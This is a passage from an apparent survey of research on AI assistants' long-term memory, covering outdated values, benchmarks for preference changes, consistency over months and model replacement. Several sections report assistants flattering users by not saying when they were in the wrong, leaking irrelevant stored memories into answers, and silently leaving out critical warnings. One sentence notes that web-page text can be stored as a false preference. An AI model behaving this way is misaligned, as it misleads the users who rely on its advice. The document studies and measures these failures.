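### When an old value comes up again

A correction can also lose its effect if the old value comes up again later, as Guo, Fang and colleagues found in *When Context Changes* (2026). In their test dialogues, the user changed a preference about meals, music or ways of learning, and later remarked that the earlier choice was no longer current. They varied only the position of this remark, placing it either 2 to 8 or 20 to 32 messages before a question about the preference. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the old value in 36.7% of 600 dialogues when the remark was close to the question and in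 14.8% when it was further away. GPT-4o did not give the old value in either case.

When the late remark didn't say that the choice was out of date, GPT-4o did make this mistake, giving the old value in 19.0% of answers. But a person might do the same, since a user who brings up gluten-free meals again may have gone back to them.

Many successive changes are harder to track than one. When 256 outdated values came before the current one, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34. But newer models still made many errors when the changes depended on one another. Guo and colleagues gave them warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations and asked for the current contents of one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although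 both got all 40 right when given a list of the final contents. Few users give an assistant a record with so many interdependent changes, so results on these logs are a weak guide to performance in personal chats.

To check whether the smaller models had lost the new value, the researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the current value from a model's internal state. When Qwen gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%, so the model had the information but didn't use it.

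Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of the text. In a simplified model with one layer, the current value has attention score s_c and the k old values have scores s_1 to s_k. The odds of choosing the current value over any old one are

e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s_1/T) + … + e^(s_k/T)),

where T controls how strongly the model favors high scores. If all the scores are equal, the odds are 1 to k, so with four old values the model picks the current one only a fifth of the time. Each further old value lowers the odds without affecting what the model knows. Shifting attention toward the current value raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7 to 88.6%. This supports the explanation but isn't yet a practical remedy, because the software that shifted the attention had to identify the current value first.

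### Changes the user only implies

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Unrelated sessions from LongMemEval extend the histories to up to 150,000 tokens.

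Each scenario has three questions. The first is directly about whether the old fact still holds. The second presupposes the old fact, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, and tests whether the assistant uses the updated fact without being asked about it. The table shows the share of correct answers for selected systems.

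| System | Notices change: same fact | Notices change: linked fact | Resists old premise: same fact | Resists old premise: linked fact | Acts on change: same fact | Acts on change: linked fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% |
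| LightMem | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% |
| CUPMem | 91.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best ordinary model, with 55.2% overall, but its results depended heavily on the wording of the question. It would usually notice that the user had moved if asked whether they still lived in Seattle, but it mostly went along with requests that assumed they still did. A benchmark with only direct questions would have given it 92% on this kind of change.

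Some failures are less serious than others. A reply that gives a bike maintenance plan to a user on crutches fails because it doesn't address the change, but it does little harm, since the bike may still need maintenance. Some of the expected inferences are also open to doubt. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved, but they could be on a long trip. Although experts reviewed and edited every scenario, asking where the user lives now would often be more helpful than assuming a move.

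LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that run on GPT-4o-mini. Chao and colleagues traced LightMem's failures to the way it handles new information. For the first two kinds of question, its search returned the evidence of the change in 77.5% of cases. But when the question assumed the old fact, LightMem still failed in 99% of the cases where it had retrieved that evidence. This was partly because of how it stored information. When the new evidence arrived, LightMem found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. It kept both versions without recording which was current.

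CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes that decision when it stores a new session. It looks for older entries that the new information might affect, including ones on other subjects, and marks each as current, out of date or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from noticing changes and rejecting old premises. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system, so marking a fact as outdated doesn't ensure the assistant will plan around the new situation.

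### HorizonBench's scores and what lowers them

STALE mostly concerns circumstances, where common sense limits what can still be true. HorizonBench concerns preferences, which are harder to infer. In each of its 4,245 questions, the model picks from five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the replies usually reflects the old preference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 52.8%, and the average was 26.3%. Ten models, including seven of the eight from OpenAI, scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing.

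These scores are low in large part because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five chose a wrong reply. This removes questions that a model can answer from the replies alone. If the five models had guessed independently, about 33% of the 45,006 candidates would have passed, since (4/5)^5 is 0.33. Only 9.4% did, so the text the models saw must often have pointed to the right reply. In the questions that remained, such clues tend to point to a wrong reply, and a model that relies on them can easily do worse than chance. When Li and colleagues required only three of the five models to be wrong, the average score was 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%.

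Change accounts for little of the difficulty. The average score was 25.1% on preferences that had changed and 27.9% on those that hadn't. GPT-5 scored only 15.4% on unchanged preferences.

The models' choice of wrong replies gives more direct evidence of update failure. The outdated preference made up 29.2% of errors on average, compared with the 25% expected if the models had chosen evenly among the four wrong replies. All 25 models were above 25%, and for 23 of them the excess was statistically significant. But nearly all of the excess comes from the questions o3 wrote, which are less than a quarter of the total.

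The 29.2% figure may still understate the effect. With the looser filter, the outdated preference accounted for 54.3% of errors, perhaps because fewer questions had another tempting wrong reply. Multiple choice can also hide the problem. On another benchmark of changing preferences, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with and without answer options, but the old preference accounted for 82.1% of its errors when it wrote its own answers and only 29.4% when it chose from a list. HorizonBench therefore gives reasonable evidence that models favor outdated preferences, but a poor estimate of how often they would do so in conversation.

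### What one added sentence shows

A model could miss a changed preference because it overlooks the relevant conversations or because it reads them but doesn't infer the change. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They first gave each model the full history. The second version kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, described the life event or later expressed the new preference, about 5,300 tokens in total. In a third version, they added one sentence, in which the user states the new preference, to the conversation about the event.

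| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a stated change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Neither model did better with the shorter text, so finding the evidence was not the main obstacle. The added sentence raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and Gemini's by 11 (3 to 19).

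Two further versions tested whether the models were only matching words. In one, the user described the new preference without naming it, and in the other, the user mentioned clearing out an email inbox. GPT-6 Astra gained 16.9 points from the description and nothing from the inbox remark, which is strong evidence that it had failed to infer the change. The evidence is much weaker for Gemini, which gained 6.7 points from the description and 4.6 from the inbox remark, neither clearly different from zero.

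GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time when the user stated the change outright, so failing to infer the change can't explain all its errors. Some of the replies may not express their intended preference clearly. When the two models read single replies and named the preference each reflected, they agreed with the generator about 82% of the time. Unclear replies would explain some of the remaining errors, but hardly an error rate of about half.

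A memory system that searches the history has an additional problem with implied changes, because the conversation that implies a change may not resemble the later request. For example, a conversation about a restaurant fire doesn't resemble a request for encouragement before a debate. Keyword search returned the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less than the 22.1% expected from picking messages at random. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on changed preferences with the full history and 42.2% with keyword search. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini scored lower when they first wrote notes on the relevant conversations (21.5% and 42.0%) than when they read the conversations directly, even though they were instructed to record any changed preference.

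### Whether the event determines the new preference

These results count as failures only if a careful reader could work out the new preference. Li and colleagues had human annotators check 60 items. For 36 of them, the event was the only evidence that the preference had changed, and a majority of annotators agreed with the generator on 83.3% of these. For the other 24, the user had later expressed the new preference, and a majority agreed on 91.7%.

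The annotators had an easier task than the models. Li and colleagues told the annotators which preference to consider, what it had been before and which event might have changed it. The models had to recognize that the event mattered and then match the preference to one of five replies. Li and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the complete questions because, they say, each history is as long as a book. But people could read the 5,300-token versions in under half an hour, and their scores would show how much of the gap is due to the models.

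On the 42 items where all three annotators agreed with the generator, the 25 older models averaged 29.9%, only slightly above their overall average, so disputable questions don't explain their low scores. GPT-6 Astra, given the full history, scored 33.3% on these items. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%, compared with 63.5% in the sample of 200. With only 42 items, this difference could be chance, but some of Gemini's apparent errors may be reasonable readings of unclear evidence.

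HorizonBench can also mark a reasonable answer wrong, and agreement among annotators doesn't rule this out. In Li and colleagues' survey, only 17.5% of events were followed by large changes in preferences, so an assistant that learns only of a fire often has good reason to keep the old preference. HorizonBench treats that choice as an error whenever the generator has changed the preference. In 109 of the experiment's 200 questions, the event was the only evidence of the new preference. GPT-6 Astra answered 20.2% of these correctly, compared with 35.2% of the other 91, where the user had later expressed the new preference. The second figure is better evidence of a failure, because the model had evidence beyond the event. For the first group, a real assistant could ask which kind of help the user wants, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that.

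### Many revisions over weeks and months

HorizonBench and STALE test one change at a time. In real use, changes accumulate, and a single task can depend on many of them. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced Memora, which follows ten invented professionals over a week, a month and a quarter. The simulator records what is true after every session as preferences shift, expenses add up and users cancel plans. In the quarterly version, questions draw on an average of 28 earlier sessions and 15 updates or deletions.

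The questions test remembering, reasoning or recommending. Remembering includes tasks such as producing a project summary with all its later additions. Reasoning involves combining facts, for instance to work out what is left of a monthly budget. Recommending involves making suggestions that fit the user's current tastes, so a user who has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films should get something else.

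Most memory scores check only whether the right information appears in a reply. Memora also subtracts points for outdated information:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F)), with λ = N_out / (N_in + N_out)

P is the share of required items that the reply includes, and F is the share of outdated items that it leaves out. N_in and N_out are the numbers of required and outdated items. Suppose a film recommendation should reflect three current preferences and ignore an old one for Nolan films. A reply that reflects all three but also suggests a Nolan film has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 1/4, and scores 0.75. That penalty is mild, given that the user may well judge the reply by the unwanted suggestion.

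Uddin and colleagues tested four language models, each with and without extra reasoning, and six memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the lowest and highest scores out of 100.

| Task | Language models, week | Language models, quarter | Memory systems, week | Memory systems, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | 20–28 | 17–23 | 40–72 | 15–41 |
| Recommending | 43–55 | 44–53 | 35–69 | 34–46 |
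| Reasoning | 4–7 | 1–9 | 2–30 | 1–11 |

The memory systems scored far higher than the language models on remembering after a week but lost much of that lead over the quarter. The language models had no memory system and received only as much of the history as fit in the context window, which explains part of their low scores on the longer histories. They did about as well as the memory systems on recommendations, where a plausible suggestion can earn points even if the model has missed some of the user's preferences.

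Outdated information lowered the memory systems' scores more as the histories grew. The average deduction, summed over the three tasks, rose from 18.2 points out of 300 after a week to 29.5 after a quarter. The deductions also changed the ranking in the monthly test. MemoryOS and A-Mem included more of the required information than Nemori, with 112.8 and 112.0 points to Nemori's 105.4, but after the deductions Nemori led with 90.0, ahead of MemoryOS with 84.4 and A-Mem with 82.5.

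But update failures were the main cause of errors on only one of the three tasks. The researchers read 25 wrong answers per task, all from the best memory system for that task. Outdated memories caused 16 of the errors in recommendations. Retrieving only part of the information caused 18 of the errors in remembering and all 25 in reasoning, so a system that discarded every outdated memory would still have failed most of the budget questions.

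Memora also contains far more conversation than most people have. Its users average about 22 sessions a day, or nearly 2,000 in three months, compared with fewer than one a day in HorizonBench. Uddin and colleagues regard Memora as easier than real use because it records every change explicitly and real users are more ambiguous. That is true of the individual changes but not of the number of sessions.

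Newer models didn't do much better in *When Memory Spans Months*, a follow-up by Genies, the company where some of the researchers work. It tested two Claude models (Fable 5 and Opus 4.7), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On the quarterly history, they scored 13 to 25 on remembering and 48 to 73 on recommending. On reasoning, Claude Fable 5 scored 10 in one test and 5 in another, while the other models scored zero at every length. However, Genies tested only one of the ten invented users, an academic researcher. Memora averages 15 questions per user for the weekly and monthly histories and 30 for the quarterly one, across all three tasks. A zero in reasoning therefore means failing perhaps five or ten questions, too few to tell whether these models have improved.

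## Whether the assistant itself stays consistent

An assistant can fail by changing its answers when nothing relevant has happened, as well as by missing a change in the user's life. Most memory benchmarks can't detect unwarranted changes because they ask each question only once, and detecting a change requires at least two answers from different dates.

Five aspects of an assistant's behavior could reasonably stay constant over months.

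| What stays constant | Possible measure | When a change is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | Ask the same question in several sessions and count contradictions | The fact has changed, or the earlier answer was wrong |
| Advice on similar cases | Present matched cases and compare the recommendations | The cases differ in something the advice depends on |
| Commitments to the user | List what the assistant agreed to do and check later sessions | The user has released it from the agreement, or the task is over |
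| Manner | Rate tone, length and role in each session | The user has asked for something else, or the occasion calls for it |
| Adherence to the user's constraints | Make requests that invite a violation and count the violations | The user has lifted the constraint, or it has expired |

Each measure needs the rule in the last column because a difference between two answers isn't necessarily a fault. In one of Natangelo's examples, an assistant says that the evidence supports a claim, then weakens this to "there are debates" after the user objects. This is drift because the user offered no new evidence. If the user had pointed to a new study, the same change could have been a proper revision.

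Software can measure how far an answer has moved, but it can't apply such a rule by itself. *SPASM* (2026), a method for generating conversations between simulated people, asks each persona the same questions before and during a conversation and calculates

drift_t = d(e(r_t), e(r_0)),

where r_0 is the first answer, r_t is the answer at time t, e converts text into an embedding, and d is the cosine distance between two embeddings. For an assistant, this would suit manner better than advice. "You can afford to quit" and "You can't afford to quit" differ by one word and may have similar embeddings, while two friendly rewordings of the same advice could be further apart.

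### The same question in January and June

Suppose a user asks in January whether to quit their job and go freelance. Their savings would cover three months of expenses, and the assistant advises them to wait until they have enough for six. They ask again in June. In one version of the test, their finances haven't changed. In the other, they mentioned in April that they had inherited enough to live on for a year. To be consistent with its January advice, the assistant should still advise waiting in the first version but say that they can afford to quit in the second.

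| June advice, finances unchanged | June advice, after inheritance | Score | Agreement with January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (consistent) | Wait (update failure) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Quit (drift) | Quit (justified change) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Wait (consistent) | Quit (justified change) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Quit (drift) | Wait (update failure) | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Counting how often the June advice matches January's would give the best and worst of these assistants the same score. It would also rank the assistant that never changes its advice above the one that gets both versions right.

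Researchers need to repeat the question on each date, because models answer with some randomness. If a model advises waiting 80% of the time, two answers on the same day will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If the model advises waiting with probability p in January and q in June, answers from different months will disagree more often than answers from the same month, by (p − q)² on average. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, answers from different months disagree 62% of the time, and answers from the same month disagree 37% of the time on average. The 25-point difference is due to the change between January and June.

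The designer also has to decide in advance which facts matter. An inheritance clearly does, and a new hobby probably doesn't. A new baby could justify different advice even if the user's savings stay the same, so a test that tracked only savings would count a sensible change in advice as drift.

### How memory can cause inconsistency

By June, the assistant may have stored that the user dislikes their manager, admires people who take risks and wants short answers. These facts don't affect how long three months of savings will last, but they can change the advice because they are in the model's input in June and weren't in January.

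Jain, Park and colleagues tested something close to this using their two weeks of real conversations. The participants, all US college students, had each sent a study chatbot an average of 90 messages. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. In each case, the forum's readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

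Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 Mini 73%. Adding a memory profile raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the full conversations instead raised it by 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the conversations.

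Unrelated machine-written chats of the same length also raised the rate, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, so not all of the effect comes from knowing the user. Whatever the cause, the models changed their verdicts on the same conflict without being given any relevant new fact, which counts as drift under the rule in the job example.

PersistBench isolates the effect of individual memories. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 200 items on memories leaking between areas of life, 200 on sycophancy and 100 where the model should use its memories. Each item has a question and 4 to 16 stored facts. A search program repeatedly varied the facts and questions, keeping the versions that most reliably made three models fail. The researchers then tried the best versions on other models and checked every item by hand.

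The researchers generated three replies to each of the 400 risky items and counted the item as failed if any reply was bad. If the replies were independent, the median failure rates of 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy would correspond to about 22% and 69% per reply. Replies to the same item tend to resemble each other, so the true rates per reply lie between these figures and the published ones. When the researchers swapped the memories between items, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which is good evidence that particular memories caused the failures and that the models weren't just answering badly.

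Showing the model fewer memories reduces leakage and sycophancy, but it also makes the model fail more often when memory is useful. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures on items where memory was useful rose from 20% to 97%. Using a separate model to select the memories was a better compromise, with 31% leakage and 27% failures on those items, but it barely reduced sycophancy.

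### Over-personalization

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests complete memory systems with 1,700 questions built from LoCoMo's conversations. It checks answers for irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition. The researchers ran six language models with four memory systems and without memory. Adding memory lowered a model's overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

With GPT-4o-mini, for instance, the score fell from 83.1 out of 100 without memory to 56.0 with plain retrieval and 41.9 with MemOS, a more elaborate system. On LoCoMo's ordinary questions, MemOS did better than plain retrieval, scoring 77.9% against 48.7%. A developer choosing between the two by recall score would therefore pick the one that was worse at leaving out the user's details.

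The size of the drop is partly due to the benchmark's design. A model without memory can hardly make an irrelevant personal reference, and GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 on the questions unrelated to the user's interests. Just over half of the questions test for repetition, which may not be a fault. Hu and colleagues score it as 1 minus the average similarity between a model's answers to related questions, so varied answers score higher. An assistant that keeps suggesting vegetarian dishes to a vegetarian could lose points for consistency the user wants.

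In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, published in September, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) found that models that use an irrelevant memory can usually tell that it is irrelevant. They first asked models only to label each stored preference as one to apply or suppress in a given situation. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B correctly labeled 99% of the preferences it should suppress. When asked to write the reply, it used those preferences heavily, with a leakage score of 9.44 out of 10.

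The researchers then had the models label the preferences and write the reply in one go. In 11 of 12 comparisons, wrong labels that the model followed outnumbered right labels that it ignored. Ministral-3-8B correctly suppressed 84% of the preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to answer. To find out why, Jang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two labels:

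s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

A positive s means that the model favors applying the preference. Just instructing the model to write an answer afterwards raised s for both relevant and irrelevant preferences, but the model still separated them about as well as before. For example, if s rose from −1 to 0.5 for an irrelevant preference and from 2 to 3.5 for a relevant one, the relevant preference would still score higher, but the model would now apply both. Subtracting a constant from s reduced leakage and kept most of the useful personalization. This supports the explanation, but the correction requires access to the model's probabilities, which users of a finished product don't have.

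### What a wish for short answers removes

Some stored preferences apply to a question but still change the answer in ways the user wouldn't want. In Cahyono's November 2026 test of everyday decisions, a stored preference for short answers made all five models leave out critical information more often. This is nearly a pure consistency test, because the question and the facts about the user stay the same and only one line of memory changes. Each scenario has two or three critical items, such as a warning about carbon monoxide, and an item counts as missing only if two model graders both mark it absent.

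When the assistant's memory included a preference for short answers, 78 to 96% of the answers that left out a critical item did not indicate that anything was missing. A measure that compared only the main recommendation would therefore rate many of these answers as consistent. The user in the job example could get the same advice in both months, but the June answer could omit the earlier warning about losing their employer's health insurance.

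Twenty of the scenarios are choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take a train or fly. Without a stored preference for shorter answers, the models almost always set out the trade-off and picked an option outright in at most 3% of answers. With the preference stored, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked one outright in 38% of answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33% and GPT-6 Luna in 3%, even though a user who wants shorter answers may not want the assistant to decide.

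Assistants can also store preferences that the user never stated. After a chat in which the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms, the models recorded this as a general trait in 78 to 100% of cases. Four of the five models then left out critical items 5 to 14 points more often on unrelated subjects. Some of that increase came from having had an earlier chat at all. When the comparison was with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek showed a clear effect. Text from a web page can also end up in memory as a false preference, with larger effects on some models.

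Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder test, where the user also asked for a simple answer. The first told the model not to omit anything important, and to say so if it left out details. This cut unannounced omissions to 2–8% of answers, but the models mostly just added disclaimers, and Gemini still left out a critical item in 58% of answers, down from 68%. The second had the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, which restored more of the content in four of the five models.

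### Constraints and working agreements

An assistant also has to keep to constraints that the user never phrased as instructions. In an example from *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions. Much later, they ask whether to start a new TV series. The researchers removed pairs in which the remark and the later question had similar wording, so that a search for words from the question wouldn't easily find the constraint. They then inserted the remaining pairs into LoCoMo's conversations. A model grader accepts any reply consistent with the constraint.

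The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26.1% on these questions and 71.8% on the original LoCoMo questions. GPT-4o scored 21.1% when it read the whole conversation and between 14.9% and 17.2% with three memory systems. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The gap does show that a model can recall stated facts well and still fail to act on them. A test covering months would also need an expiry date for each constraint, because an assistant can also make the mistake of advising against television after the exam is over.

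In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say they study "persona consistency", by which they mean how well replies fit the user's developing preferences, not whether the assistant keeps its own character. Their design still comes close to the January and June test with unchanged finances. They ask the system for help once the user has expressed all the relevant preferences, and again at the end of the history, after sessions on unrelated topics. Nothing relevant changes in between, so a system that was right the first time should still be right.

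All seven retrieval and memory systems were less accurate at the later point. Models that read the whole history declined less on tasks in a single area of life, but most of them also became less accurate when a task combined several areas. Multiple-choice scores understated the problem. On the combined tasks, the seven systems chose the right reply 61 to 73% of the time, but when they had to write their own, their first attempt satisfied a simulated user only 20 to 33% of the time.

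An assistant may also need to remember agreements with the user about how it should work, such as checking the budget before suggesting any purchase or commenting on drafts without rewriting them. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) generated 3,065 histories averaging about 17 sessions and labeled three kinds of such information: the assistant's role and its limits, its working methods with this user, and rules it has learned from the user's feedback.

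Twenty models answered 78.7 to 96.3% of the questions correctly when they were given the right memories. When they had to build and search their own memory, open-weight models averaged 47.7% and proprietary ones 57.4%. The models recorded only about 15 to 18% of what the annotators considered worth keeping, and about four in five of their deletions were wrong. If a deleted entry described an agreement, the assistant would have no record of making it.

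Questions about the working relationship were easier than questions about the user. The open-weight models averaged 55.1% on the former and 40.3% on the latter. This may be because users tend to state working rules explicitly. However, DyadMem tests whether a model can answer questions about an agreement, not whether it follows the agreement, so a model could describe the budget rule perfectly and still suggest a purchase without checking.

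### Drift within a conversation

Research on "persona drift" covers changes in the assistant's own manner, but more often over hours or conversation turns than over months. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites 2024 tests in which LLaMA-2-70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

How consistent an assistant stays depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal state of Qwen 3 32B as it talked with GPT-5, which played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects. Qwen stayed close to its usual assistant character when discussing code or writing, but moved much further away in conversations about the user's emotional problems or the nature of AI.

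Long coding sessions can still produce drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests 23 models from ten organizations on transcripts of coding work, the main one with 9,643 steps. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Most of the change was in tone and in how the models described themselves. However, each model was continuing a transcript that another model had written, so the results don't show how far it would have drifted through its own replies.

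Starting a new session clears the context window, which should remove this kind of drift unless something carries it over, as a summary might. In *ContextEcho*, condensing the earlier text didn't reliably restore the original manner, but inserting a single anchor largely did. Where software puts the description of the assistant's character may also matter. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines an agent that lost its persona when the description was still in the conversation but no longer in the system-level instructions.

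Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "drift" in another sense in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*. Eighty people aged 65 or over used a voice assistant for three days, in sessions that followed a set plan for topics such as memory training or exercise. The assistant drifted when it left the plan, for instance by giving advice during an assessment. This happened in 455 of 4,338 turns (10.5%) across 449 sessions. The researchers treat this figure as exploratory because the automated labels were less reliable than their other measures. In the exercise sessions, the rate rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. The study measured whether the assistant kept to a task within a conversation of about six minutes, so it does not show whether an assistant changes over months.

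### When the company replaces the model

An assistant's most abrupt change over several months can come from the company replacing its model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users after complaints. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with GPT-5 Instant and Thinking. GPT-5 had therefore lasted about six months, the length of one HorizonBench history. A benchmark that tests one fixed model does not include this kind of change, even if its simulated history spans months.

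The complaints give some evidence of how replacement affects users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in English and Japanese right after the switch. One Japanese user described the old model as "like a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. Others complained of uneven performance or asked to choose the earlier model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) also found practical losses. Users had spent time learning GPT-4o's quirks, refining their prompts and building work processes around its output, and some of that effort no longer helped with GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) identifies the handling of the transition as a separate theme, including short notice and replacements that weren't ready.

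These studies describe what upset the people who posted, but they don't measure how common such reactions were. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people. The figure is also a poor measure of how many people noticed the original switch, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and only paying users could choose it.

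Complaints don't establish what changed in the model, either. Users said the newer models were colder, but according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no published study had measured whether they were. The paper compared GPT generations in its own clinical study and concluded that the difference wasn't in empathy.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave different models the same memories, so their results indicate more directly what replacing a model can do. Irrelevant memories distorted GPT-4o's answers on 13% of the items and GPT-5.2's on 4%. GPT-4o failed to make full use of helpful memories on 53%, compared with 23% for GPT-5.2. A user whose assistant switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 could find that it suddenly remembered them better, although its notes had not changed. ChatGPT's own instructions to the model could make the effect larger or smaller.

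Business customers get some help with such changes. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says notice periods give developers time to test their applications with the new model, though the notice for a preview model may be only two weeks. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says customers are moved automatically to the newest models but can choose to keep access to some older ones for a limited time. A person who uses the assistant for recipes and career advice has no comparable way to check what will change.

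A benchmark could also test replacing the model, with little extra work. One model would write the memory notes from January to March, and its successor would read them and answer in June. The researcher would ask both models the same questions several times, with the same notes, to separate the effect of the new model from ordinary randomness. The rule for justified change would also have to cover corrections of the old model's mistakes. If the new model advises against quitting because the old one had miscalculated the user's savings, the assistant should tell the user that its earlier advice was wrong.

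## Tests in which the assistant converses and acts

Most benchmarks use fixed transcripts, so the assistant being tested didn't choose what to ask or advise in them. If it has no memory system of its own, it didn't choose what to record either. Its mistakes therefore can't affect later sessions.

Suppose a user asks on June 1 for a plan to run 10 kilometers by the end of the month and mentions a sore knee. One assistant asks about the knee, learns that a physiotherapist has advised two weeks of rest, and schedules the first run for June 15. Another assistant doesn't ask and schedules it for June 2. With the second assistant, the knee is worse by June 10, and the user's next few sessions are about pain relief and a refund for a race. That assistant's notes still contain the abandoned training plan. A test with a fixed transcript would give both assistants the same history, perhaps including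 the physiotherapist's advice, which only the first would have discovered.

### How AMemGym works

In *AMEMGYM*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) had each assistant hold the conversations itself. They prepared every simulated user in advance, starting from the test questions. A model read the profile of an invented person and wrote ten questions that this person might ask more than once, such as how to plan their career. It also listed the facts that a good answer depends on, such as years of experience and family status, with a few possible values for each. The current values of these facts made up the user's hidden state.

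The state changes ten times over the simulated months, and an invented event explains each change, as in HorizonBench. For each question, a model also writes a different answer for every relevant combination of values. A checking step keeps an answer only if another model can tell which combination it fits.

In the live part that follows, each session opens with a prewritten message that indirectly reveals part of the state. For example, a user who asks how to stay productive without a commute or fixed hours probably works from home on a flexible schedule. GPT-4.1 then plays the user and responds to the assistant. The assistant has to remember the resulting conversation, using its memory system if it has one. In the standard version, each of the 20 users has about 47 sessions.

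At the end of each of the 11 periods, the assistant answers the user's ten questions by choosing from four to seven options. The correct option depends on the state at the time, so it can change between tests.

A wrong choice could mean that the assistant forgot a fact or that it couldn't apply a fact it remembered. To separate these, Cheng and colleagues also test each model with the current state written into the prompt, which gives an upper bound. The memory score is

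S_memory = (S_overall − S_random) / (S_upper − S_random),

where S_overall is the assistant's accuracy and S_random is the accuracy of guessing. If an assistant gets 45% right, guessing gives 25% and the upper bound is 85%, the memory score is 0.20/0.60, or 0.33.

Every model scored above 0.8 when it received the facts it needed. As the histories grew, most fell below half of that score, and some did no better than guessing in the later periods. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are now about a year old. A harder version, with twice as many changes and longer conversations, roughly halved the memory scores of the two models tested on it.

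Memory systems helped somewhat. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.203 when it reread everything and 0.227 with plain retrieval. It scored 0.291 when a model chose which facts to store and a search retrieved them later. When the model kept all its notes in the context window instead, the score fell to 0.172, because the notes left out too much.

AMemGym captures only part of what went wrong in the running example. If the assistant recorded the knee injury incorrectly, the error would stay in its notes and could lower its later scores. But the simulated user isn't allowed to reveal any tracked facts beyond those in the opening messages, so the assistant gains nothing by asking good questions about the others. The events in the user's life are also generated in advance, so bad advice can't cause an injury.

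### Whether live conversation changes the ranking

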